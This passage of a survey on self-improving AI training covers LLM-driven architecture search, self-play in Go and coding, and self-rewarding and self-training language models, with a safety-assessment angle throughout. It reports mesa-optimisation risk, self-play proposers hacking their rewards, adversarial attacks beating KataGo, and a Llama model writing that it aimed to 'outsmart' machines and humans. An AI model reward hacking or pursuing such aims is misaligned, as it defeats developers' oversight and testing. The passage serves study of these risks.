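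The paper was first titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* and presented ASI-ARCH as artificial superintelligence for AI research, a description missing from the revised abstract. Critics suspected that the winners were ordinary designs with lucky scores, and the results partly support this suspicion. The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search, but by only 0.29 points on six new ones. They also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used at least 42% more memory. However, when the system turned its findings into design rules and applied them to three other network families, the selected variants beat all three baselines, by 0.14 to 2.05 points.

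Later systems widen the search or organise it differently. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) covers training data and training algorithms as well as architecture. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific specialities and a budget of 80 proposals. They gave every design the same amount of computing power, so slower designs trained on less text. On the test used during the search, the winning design raised the score for retrieving a fact from a long text by 21.1 points, from 28.9% to 50.0%, but on the full evaluation the score rose only from 25.8% to 29.8%. The two tests measure retrieval differently, so selecting designs on the first test may not explain the whole gap. At 1.3 billion parameters, the design still beat its baseline in every category, but its lead on this kind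 of retrieval was only 0.4 points.

*ArchSpace* (2026), a public platform for recording architecture research, notes that academic groups often compare designs at one small scale and against inconsistent baselines, which makes it hard to tell whether an improvement will hold for larger models.

Language models have not made the older methods obsolete. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave nine methods 24 hours each to improve the training of a small language model. The best classical method reached an error of 0.9768 bits per byte of text. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770, even though it could edit the training code freely while the classical methods could change only 14 settings. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which Opus could override a classical optimiser on 30% of the trials. The comparison dates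 from March 2026, and more capable models have appeared since.

### Why this is the easiest case to assess

Architecture search changes the design of a network that nobody is using yet. In the classic form, people write the search space and choose the data and the scoring method, and the search cannot alter any of them. Even *EvoTreeNAD* (2026), in which a language model proposes the designs, keeps the task, the evaluator and the metric fixed. The search ends before release, so the developer can test the finished checkpoint like any other. The results of that testing hold until someone retrains or replaces the network. The loop is also barely recursive. Zoph and Le's controller learned to propose better image classifiers, but those classifiers could not design anything.

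Some newer methods depart from this pattern. In Jeong and colleagues' system, a language model writes the search space, so people no longer decide which designs are possible. The model first designs a complete network, then divides it into up to 20 slots with up to eight alternatives each. A conventional evolutionary search then looks for the best combination. The system gave the best result on 11 of 17 tasks. People could still inspect the list of alternatives before the search begins and test the final network.

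A learned learning rule is harder to assess than a single architecture because developers reuse it across architectures. A flaw in the rule could affect every model they later train with it, rather than just the networks built on one architecture.

### The winner's score is too high

Choosing the best of many candidates also selects for luck. Suppose a search produces 1,000 networks, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and scores each on 1,000 examples with independent errors. The standard deviation of a score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 90 + 3.24 × 0.95, or 93%. Its expected accuracy on new examples is still 90%.

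With 10,000 validation examples, the winner would appear to score about 91%. The effect is also smaller if the candidates make mistakes on the same examples, as networks scored on one validation set often do. If the candidates' true accuracies differ, part of the winner's lead is real. For example, if those accuracies also have a standard deviation of 0.95 points, about half the lead should remain on new data. Zoph and Le used the test set only once, so the search did not inflate the winner's test score.

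The same thing happens when a developer selects for safety. Suppose each of 1,000 candidates gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts, and the developer tests each on 1,000 prompts and keeps the safest. A typical candidate will give about ten harmful answers, but the winner will usually give only one or two. To estimate the winner's real rate, the developer has to test it on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

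### When the search space can grow

These calculations assume a fixed list of candidates, but a self-modifying system may be able to add to the list. Wang and colleagues proposed their limit on complexity for such systems. They measure complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a set of models can label in every possible way.

The limit has to cover all the reachable models together. A set containing one model has no flexibility, but 1,024 such sets combined could reproduce every possible binary labelling of ten examples. Tuning the learning rate doesn't change the set of reachable models, but adding layers can enlarge it.

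Their rule accepts a change only if the error on the validation set falls by at least 2ε + τ. ε is a bound on the gap between measured and true error for any model within the complexity limit, and τ is the minimum reduction in true error that the developer requires. ε grows with the complexity limit and shrinks as the validation set gets larger. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 10%, the best reachable error is 4% and τ is half a percentage point, the system can make at most 12 changes.

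Developers can reuse one validation set only if they fix the complexity limit, the permitted models and the thresholds before looking at it. The system must also be unable to weaken the rule. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often perform much better on new data than worst-case theory predicts, but they argue that there is no general guarantee this will continue when a system keeps expanding its own options.

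### Searched architectures can be easier to attack

Even a correct estimate of a network's accuracy gives no information about properties the search did not measure. Pang, Xi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, compared image classifiers found by automated search with hand-designed ones. The searched networks tended to be more vulnerable to small image changes that cause wrong answers, to corrupted training data, and to attempts to copy the model by using its answers.

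Pang and colleagues trace this to the way searches save computing time. Most methods judge a candidate after little training, so they favour architectures that learn quickly at first, and the properties that help a network learn quickly also help an attacker. This tendency need not hold for every search. Developers can also include resistance to attack in the score, as Guo and colleagues did in *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2020).

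### Could a learned rule have its own objective?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers a trained system that is itself an optimiser, meaning it searches for outputs that do well by some internal objective. Training selects the system for its results, so the internal objective only has to produce good results on the training tasks. On other tasks, that objective may lead the system to do something its developers did not want.

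A learned learning rule could have this problem, because one optimisation process produces another. If every run in the discovery phase lasts 1,000 steps, for example, the outer process may favour a rule that makes fast early progress but damages longer runs. This is a mild version of the problem and requires no hidden goal. In the more serious version, the rule would steer the models it trains towards some property that was only correlated with high scores during discovery.

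The likelihood of the serious version depends on what the rule can represent and control. A small network that turns gradients into weight changes has little capacity to represent an objective of its own, and developers still choose the error from which the gradients are computed. The reinforcement-learning rule in *Nature* has more influence because it sets the agents' learning targets. Hubinger and colleagues made a theoretical argument and did not present an experiment in which a learned rule behaved this way.

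An inspector can read an AutoML-Zero program line by line. To test a learning rule encoded in a neural network, the inspector has to use it to train new models, on tasks and for lengths of time that the discovery phase did not include, and then assess those models for safety as well as performance.

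## From 2017: self-play

In self-play, a system produces its own training data by playing against itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Architecture search, by contrast, changes a network's design but still relies on people for the training data. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero made self-play famous in 2017. It started from random weights and trained without human games, whereas earlier versions of AlphaGo, including the one that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had first learned from them.

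### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network with two outputs, (p, v) = f_θ(s). Given a board position s, the network with weights θ produces a probability for each possible move, p, and a forecast of the result, v, from −1 (the player to move loses) to 1 (that player wins). Training repeats five steps:

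1. **Search.** Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations of the game, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows the moves with the highest Q + U. Q is the average forecast for the positions reached through that move so far. U is a bonus that is larger for moves the network considers probable and shrinks as the search tries them more often. At each new position, the network supplies a forecast, and the program updates the averages.
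2. **Play.** The program converts the number of times it tried each move into probabilities, π, and uses them to choose its move. It then does the same for the other side.
3. **Scoring.** When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. For each position, the program records z = 1 if the player to move went on to win and z = −1 otherwise.
4. **Training.** The program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².
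5. **Selection.** After every 1,000 training steps, the new checkpoint plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over the production of training games.

The first term of the loss penalises wrong forecasts of the winner, and the second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those from the search. The third discourages large weights, and c sets its strength. The 55% threshold makes it unlikely that a checkpoint passes by luck, because one exactly as strong as its opponent would pass only about 2% of the time.

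The loop works because the search looks ahead and usually finds better moves than the network proposes. Training teaches the network to propose those moves without searching, so the next search starts from better proposals. Search still helped at the end of training. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

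After three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

### Why the rules were enough

AlphaGo Zero's developers gave it the legal moves, a scoring rule, the shape of the board and its symmetries. They also chose the network's design, and they used the kind of statistical optimisation found in AutoML to tune the search settings. The system could not change any of this.

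The scoring rule is an exact verifier, so z is correct even when both players are terrible, as they were in the first, nearly random games. If the program had instead graded its games with its own forecast, v, it could have trained on its own mistakes. Playing an equal also gives the program a steady mix of wins and losses to learn from. Human examples were a poor substitute for self-play. A network that Silver and colleagues trained on human games predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught program did, but it was losing to that program within 24 hours.

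Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the system learned from "the strongest player in the world: AlphaGo itself". It trained only against itself. The rules of Go determine who won each game, but not whether the winner's moves would have worked against an opponent who played differently.

### Beating a superhuman program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such an opponent for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and during its search it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network but not read its weights. They trained the adversary first against early, weak checkpoints of KataGo,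 then against stronger ones with more search.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

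They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a deeper weakness. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. With ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the move before. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

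The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but its strategy is simple enough for people to learn. One of the researchers, a Go expert, used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

### Later defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it beat the defended program in 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up a representation of the board from small patches, while a vision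 transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives results for attackers trained against the defended programs. The 65% and 27% figures are also in *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
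| | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker almost never beat the nine-round program at 4,096 positions, a setting at which the original attack had nearly always succeeded. Resisting any one known attack took little computing power. But the defences did not protect against variants of those attacks that a person would find no harder to handle, and some successful attackers needed only about 5% of the computing power spent on the program they beat.

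The vision transformer had the same weakness, so the convolutional design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only against opponents similar to itself is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, but did not test this in Go.

### Average strength and the worst case

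An Elo rating summarises a program's results against a particular pool of players. The ring attacker would rate below an amateur and KataGo far above a professional, yet the attacker beats KataGo. Exploitability measures the worst case, which is how much a program loses to the opponent best suited to beating it. An idealised form of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training did not reach one. Go is too large for anyone to calculate exploitability exactly. A trained attacker can show that a weakness exists, but if it fails, a better one might still succeed.

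An assessor therefore has to train an attacker against the system as well as measure its average performance. Attacks found on old checkpoints are not enough to test new ones. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary trained against an early KataGo checkpoint did not transfer well to later ones, and that the strongest attack on the latest checkpoint did not transfer well to that early one. AlphaGo Zero's selection step would not detect these changes in vulnerability, because it only tests whether the new version beats the old one.

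Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But in other respects Go should favour the defender, because the attacker can only make legal moves, KataGo is far stronger than any human, and it trained to resist opponents.

### Language models that set their own problems

In Go, the task is always to win, and the opponent determines how hard that is. A language model that learns by self-play needs a source of problems as well as a way to check its answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to both propose and solve coding problems, and used a Python interpreter to check its answers.

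Each problem has three parts: a program, an input and the resulting output. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. To create a problem of either of the first two kinds, the model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs them. The system rejects programs that fail, use restricted packages or give different outputs on two runs. It stores the valid problems and later shows the model some of them, with an instruction to propose something different.

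The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, apart from penalties for wrong answers and bad formatting. For the proposer, the system has the current model attempt each problem several times and calculates its success rate, r̄. The proposer's reward is

r = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1, and r = 1 − r̄ otherwise.

Zhao and colleagues wanted problems of moderate difficulty, but their rule for rewarding proposed problems favors the hardest ones that the model can still sometimes solve. A problem that the model solves half the time receives a reward of 0.5, while one that it solves once in ten attempts receives 0.9. Trivial and impossible problems receive no reward. The rewards for proposing and solving problems update the same weights.

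The method raised the average coding and mathematics score of Alibaba's seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, which had trained on problems chosen by people, scored 1.8 points lower. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at three billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training, since the starting models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code. Learning to set problems contributed less than learning to solve them. In a test on the seven-billion-parameter general-purpose Qwen2.5 model, training it only to solve problems gave a score of 45.4, compared with 46.8 for training it to set them as well.

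Zhao and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, and noticed worrying passages in its reasoning. In one, which they called an "uh-oh moment", the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One passage does not show that self-play caused the reasoning or that the model would act on it, but later experiments did measure a loss of safety in Absolute Zero models. Zhao and colleagues say that the method still needs oversight and that they did not address the problem of how to manage such systems safely.

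### Improvement, plateaus and collapse

Absolute Zero can run code to check an answer, but most questions in ordinary language have no such test. R-Zero, by Huang and colleagues, also has a proposer and a solver, but rewards the proposer according to how often the solver gives the same answer when it repeats a question. *R-Diverse* (2026) compares R-Zero with its own method, which tries to keep the problems varied. With a four-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average mathematics score fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth, while R-Diverse's was still improving and reached 52.6.

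Agreement is a poor guide to quality because a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that once a solver's answers converge on a false consensus, corrupted problems receive higher rewards than clean ones, since agreement is easiest on ambiguous questions. It also separates the reward from the gate, the filter that selects problems for training. Removing the gate caused irreversible collapse under every reward tested. Absolute Zero's gate is the set of Python checks on each new problem.

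A decline can be hard to detect early. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that R-Zero's proposer soon stopped producing usefully different problems, but the change did not show up in standard measures of variety in wording. Randomly withholding words from the proposer improved the solver by 4.4 points on average at eight billion parameters. The solver's score can also be misleading. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models' first answers became more accurate, but their answers became less varied and they did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

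Chen and colleagues attribute collapse to weak evaluators, but a strong evaluator may not be enough. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies self-play with the proof checker Lean, which can confirm that a proof is correct but does not assess whether the theorem was worth proving. The paper argues that long runs stall because the proposer learns to hack its reward with artificially complicated problems that teach the solver nothing.

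To fix this, they gave the model a third role, the guide, which scores each proposed problem for clarity and for relevance to a set of unsolved target problems. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. Self-play can therefore keep improving a model for much longer than R-Zero's results suggest, at least when proofs can be checked and the target problems are fixed.

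*J-Zero* (2026) keeps the loop going by training the judge alongside the proposer and solver, so that the judge's standards stay above the solver's level. A frozen judge did not sustain improvement in the same way. The experiments used models of up to eight billion parameters. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that neither better rewards nor joint training guarantees lasting progress unless the new problems contain more that the model can learn.

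### When the system chooses its curriculum

AlphaGo Zero generated its own practice positions, but they were all Go positions. Absolute Zero's proposer can write almost any program that gives the same output each time. Suppose it writes a program that checks software licence keys, and sets the solver the task of finding an input the program accepts. The problem is valid, Python can check the answer, and the solver earns a reward for finding a working key. Restricting which packages the programs can use protects the computer that runs the training, but does not limit what the model learns to do.

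Developers also cannot review the training problems in advance, because the problems do not exist until training begins. Each problem depends on what the current model can solve, so two runs from the same checkpoint may train on different problems. Absolute Zero keeps every valid problem, including those that earned no reward, so inspectors could check the record during and after the run for a drift towards hacking or deception, for example. But training on harmless-looking problems can still weaken behaviour that the reward does not measure, such as refusing dangerous requests, so checking the record cannot replace testing the model.

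Developers can run the same safety tests on checkpoints throughout training, provided that neither the proposer nor the solver trains on those tests, and add attackers trained against the latest checkpoint. If the judge also changes, as in J-Zero, these outside tests are the only fixed measure. People can also keep some control over the curriculum. In the system by Bailey and colleagues, the target problems direct what the model practises, although the guide that judges relevance is the same language model.

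## From 2022: language models trained on their own output

In most self-training, people supply questions or example tasks, the model writes answers, and a filter selects which answers the next version will learn from. Absolute Zero is an exception because its model also invents the problems. By the end of 2022, researchers had tried filters ranging from an answer key to the model's own assessment of its answers. The choice of filter largely determines how far the model can improve and which faults it passes on to later versions.

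### Reasoning that reaches a known answer

Models often do better on a problem if they write out their reasoning first, but most datasets contain only questions and final answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write the missing reasoning itself. They started with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and for one test gave it ten worked examples and 9,741 questions with known answers. Each round has four steps:

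1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. The program keeps the reasoning if the answer is right.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model sees the right answer as a hint and tries again. The program keeps reasoning that now reaches the answer but deletes the hint, as if the model had solved the question unaided.
4. The program trains the original GPT-J on everything it has kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

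Without the third step, progress ends once the model stops solving new questions, because it learns nothing from its failures.

The questions came from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations. The model trained with STaR answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained to answer directly and 73.0% for a model 30 times as large.

The filter checks only the final answer. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random guess passes one time in five, whatever the reasoning. A model that has seen the hint can also work backwards to a justification. Chen and colleagues report that some later methods therefore score the intermediate steps too. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes another problem: STaR-style training often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right.

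### Tasks and answers from the same model

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write both the tasks and the answers, without an answer key. They began with a pool of 175 tasks written by people. At each step, they prompted GPT-3 with eight tasks from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and asked for new ones. GPT-3 then wrote answers to the new tasks. A filter rejected tasks worded too much like existing ones, tasks that involved images, and malformed examples, but it did not check whether the answers were right.

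This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Training on this data still raised GPT-3's score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations, scored 40.8.

Such flawed data could help because the original GPT-3 barely followed instructions. It usually produced irrelevant or repetitive text and did not stop at the right point, so even a wrong answer in the right format was a useful example. The same data would probably teach facts or arithmetic poorly.

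### Written principles

Neither of these filters checks for safety. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) made safety the goal of training. They started with a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and wrote a "constitution" of roughly ten principles.

In the first stage, the model answers a request designed to provoke a harmful reply, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises its answer according to one of the principles and rewrites it. After several rounds, the developers train a model on the final rewrites. In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a model chooses the better one according to a principle. The developers combine these choices with human judgements of helpfulness to train a preference model, which scores answers. These scores are the reward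 for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human judgements of harm. It also tended to explain its refusals, while the earlier assistants often gave evasive replies.

Bai and colleagues point out that a short list of principles is easier to understand than the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels, which nobody can summarise. However, the list records only what the developers asked for, and the preference model learned from another model's interpretation of it, which may differ from theirs. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and that automating supervision could make decisions harder to see.

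### The model as its own judge

In Constitutional AI, the preference model stays fixed while the assistant trains. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues removed this separate judge. Their model, based on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a training pair. The trained model then wrote and scored the answers for the next round, so each round of training also changed the judge.

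The training used a formula from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. An older method first fits a reward model, r, to people's preferences, and then trains the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting point. The ideal result of that training is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the same probability for the starting model. β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

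r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

A standard model of preference says that the probability of preferring the winner, y_w, to the loser, y_l, is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels out. The developer can therefore train the language model directly, with no separate reward model, by minimising the average of

−log σ(β log [π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

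At the start of training, both ratios equal 1, so the formula gives the winner a 50% chance of being preferred. With β = 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, making the winner three times as likely and the loser a third as likely raises that chance to about 55%. The formula takes only the order of the two answers from the judge, so if the judge ranks a harmful answer above a refusal, training favours the harmful answer.

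Over three versions of the model, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The model also got better at judging answers, agreeing with human rankings of pairs 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%. Before the loop began, training on examples based on human rankings had raised agreement more, from 65.1% to 78.7%.

The answers also grew to 2.3 times their original length, and models acting as judges tend to favour long answers. In a small blind comparison, Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later versions, but they did not settle whether reward hacking could occur, and they left safety evaluation to future work. The scoring instructions rewarded qualities such as relevance, clarity and expertise, and had no criterion for harm.

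*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, in which the model compares two of its own judgements of the same answer and learns from the better one. After four rounds, a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters had raised its win rate, corrected for answer length, from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% without the third role. But the extra level of judging did not remove the bias towards length. The model favoured longer judgements when it compared them, so the researchers had to filter out pairs in which the preferred judgement was too long.

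*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trained only the judge, a model that assessed answers against a list of criteria while a copy of the same model graded its reasoning. When both gave yes-or-no verdicts, training made the model more likely to answer "yes" in both roles, so its rewards rose but its accuracy did not. When the copy instead gave a score from 0 to 4, accuracy improved by 3.9 to 12.9 points, depending on the model. The copy's grading eventually became less reliable, so the method still needed a set of human-checked examples to show when to stop training. Liu and colleagues also measured the gains on human-checked examples, which may make them look somewhat larger, but the judges improved on outside benchmarks as well.

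### Reinforcement learning and self-distillation

STaR's filter is a simple form of reinforcement learning. Zelikman and colleagues show that it approximates the following gradient:

∇J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) ∇ log p(ŷᵢ, r̂ᵢ | xᵢ)]

The model writes reasoning r̂ᵢ and an answer ŷᵢ to question xᵢ, whose known answer is yᵢ. The factor 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so failed attempts add nothing to the sum.

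Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also uses the failed attempts. In a common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt is scored by how many standard deviations its reward is from the group's average. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right attempts score (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the group provides no signal.

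According to Chen and colleagues, training on self-generated data is now standard practice in industry, and it works best for code and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. But training can still be unstable even when the check is exact. They describe a 2026 study of code generation in which the success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. The reward directly tested whether the code was correct, and standard methods of limiting weight changes did not prevent the collapse.

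In the version of self-distillation that became a research topic of its own in 2026, the same model acts as both student and teacher. The student attempts a problem. The teacher is given extra information, such as a reference solution, and assigns a probability to each possible next word at every point in the student's attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student gets feedback on every word instead of a single mark at the end.

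Some variants need very little external input. One starts from questions without answers, keeps the solutions that the model judges correct, and improves results in mathematics, science and coding. Another improves code generation by training on the model's own samples without a verifier. The detailed signal also transmits unwanted habits. A teacher model that has seen the solution writes more briefly and directly, and the student model can learn this style instead of the reasoning. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that the basic method consistently fails on models trained to reason at length.

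### How errors get past a judge

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the filter matters. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 300 are right.

| Filter | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Errors in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker that passes all right answers and 5% of wrong ones | 300 | 35 | 10% |
| Judge that passes 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones | 270 | 280 | 51% |

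The judge is better than chance, but more than half of the answers it accepts for training are wrong, mainly because so many of the original answers were wrong. In general, if a is the share of answers that are right, t is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts, then the share of errors in the training set is (1 − a)f / [at + (1 − a)f].

Even this judge improves the data, raising the share of right answers from 30% to 49%. If the next model is right 49% of the time and the judge catches its mistakes at the same rate as before, the share rises to 68% in the second round and 83% in the third.

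However, the judge may miss the same mistakes every time. Suppose the 280 wrong answers it passed all involve a misconception it shares with the model. After one round, the model has unlearned the mistakes the judge can recognise and kept the others. The judge now accepts almost everything the model writes, and accuracy stays at 49%.

### The gap between generating and verifying

Self-judging relies on the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a measure of this advantage:

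gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

J(f) is the average quality of model f's answers. The first term is their average quality after verifier g has scored them and the program has removed or down-weighted those with low scores. In the invented example, the gap is about 60 points for the checker and 19 for the judge. Training on the filtered answers improves the model only if it learns to reproduce them accurately. The original answers must also vary, or the filter has nothing to choose between.

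Song and colleagues measured how much accuracy models gained by checking their own answers and choosing among them. On trivia questions the gain was below one percentage point at every size they tested, since a model that does not know a fact can rarely check it. On small Sudoku puzzles, the gain depended on the model's size. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters went from solving 8.8% to 25.8%, while a version with seven billion parameters gained nothing, even though a completed Sudoku is easy to check by following the rules.

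Song and colleagues then repeated the loop on school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models became more likely to answer correctly on the first try, but less likely to produce at least one right answer in many tries. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers, so training removed those answers and the models settled on common mistakes. They also found that part of the first-round gain came from better formatting.

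These were 2024 models, but later work finds similar limits. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model with four billion parameters taught itself to get better at logic puzzles about two or three people, but without known answers, it struggled to progress to puzzles about six to eight people. Models with 12 billion parameters or more made better use of their own feedback. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) predicts mathematically that progress slows as the gap between solver and verifier shrinks, and that the gap may never close completely.

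A different kind of check can reopen the gap. When Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed three methods of self-checking, the largest Qwen-2 model's gap was 3.7 points, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 when each method was used alone. Tests, proof checkers and new data from people can add more, because they provide information from outside the model.

### Model collapse

Other researchers asked what happens without a filter. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) describes the usual set-up, in which a model with parameters Θₖ learns from dataset Sₖ and then generates Sₖ₊₁, the only training data for the next model. In *Nature* in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported that models trained this way lose the tails of the original distribution, meaning its rare words, facts and styles, and then degenerate.

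Sampling alone can make models lose rare phrases. Suppose a phrase makes up one in 1,000 items, and each model generates 1,000 items to train the next. The chance that a given dataset lacks the phrase is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model that learns only from that dataset will give the phrase a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that developers have no reason to throw away the original data. They found that models avoid collapse when synthetic data accumulates alongside real data instead of replacing it.

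To see why, suppose each generation estimates an average from n values, generates n new values around its estimate and passes them on. If new data replaces old, every generation adds an independent error of variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the individual values, so after 100 generations the estimate's variance is 100σ²/n. If each generation keeps all the earlier data, the new values at generation k are only 1/k of the total, so the error they add is k times smaller. The estimate's variance is then (σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds 1.65σ²/n.

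Keeping real data does not solve every problem. Earlier experiments on "self-consuming" loops, which *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises, found that quality or diversity declined unless each generation received enough fresh real data. A model that stays close to its original data avoids collapse but does not necessarily improve. Improvement requires a filter that selects better answers, and the collapse experiments trained on generated data without one.

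### How far a closed loop can go

There are several theoretical arguments that self-training has limits without outside information. The best known, which Chen and colleagues discuss, is by Hector Zenil (2026). He argues that if the share of information from outside shrinks towards zero, the model's outputs lose variety and its errors grow, so it cannot improve without limit. He makes exceptions for systems that keep receiving outside information and for systems that also build explicit symbolic models.

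A second argument comes from the theory of computation. Under its assumptions, no finite amount of internal revision lets a system compute a class of problems that it could not compute before. This limit is weak in practice, because a program can become far faster and more useful while staying within the same class, and everything human engineers have built may also lie within that class.

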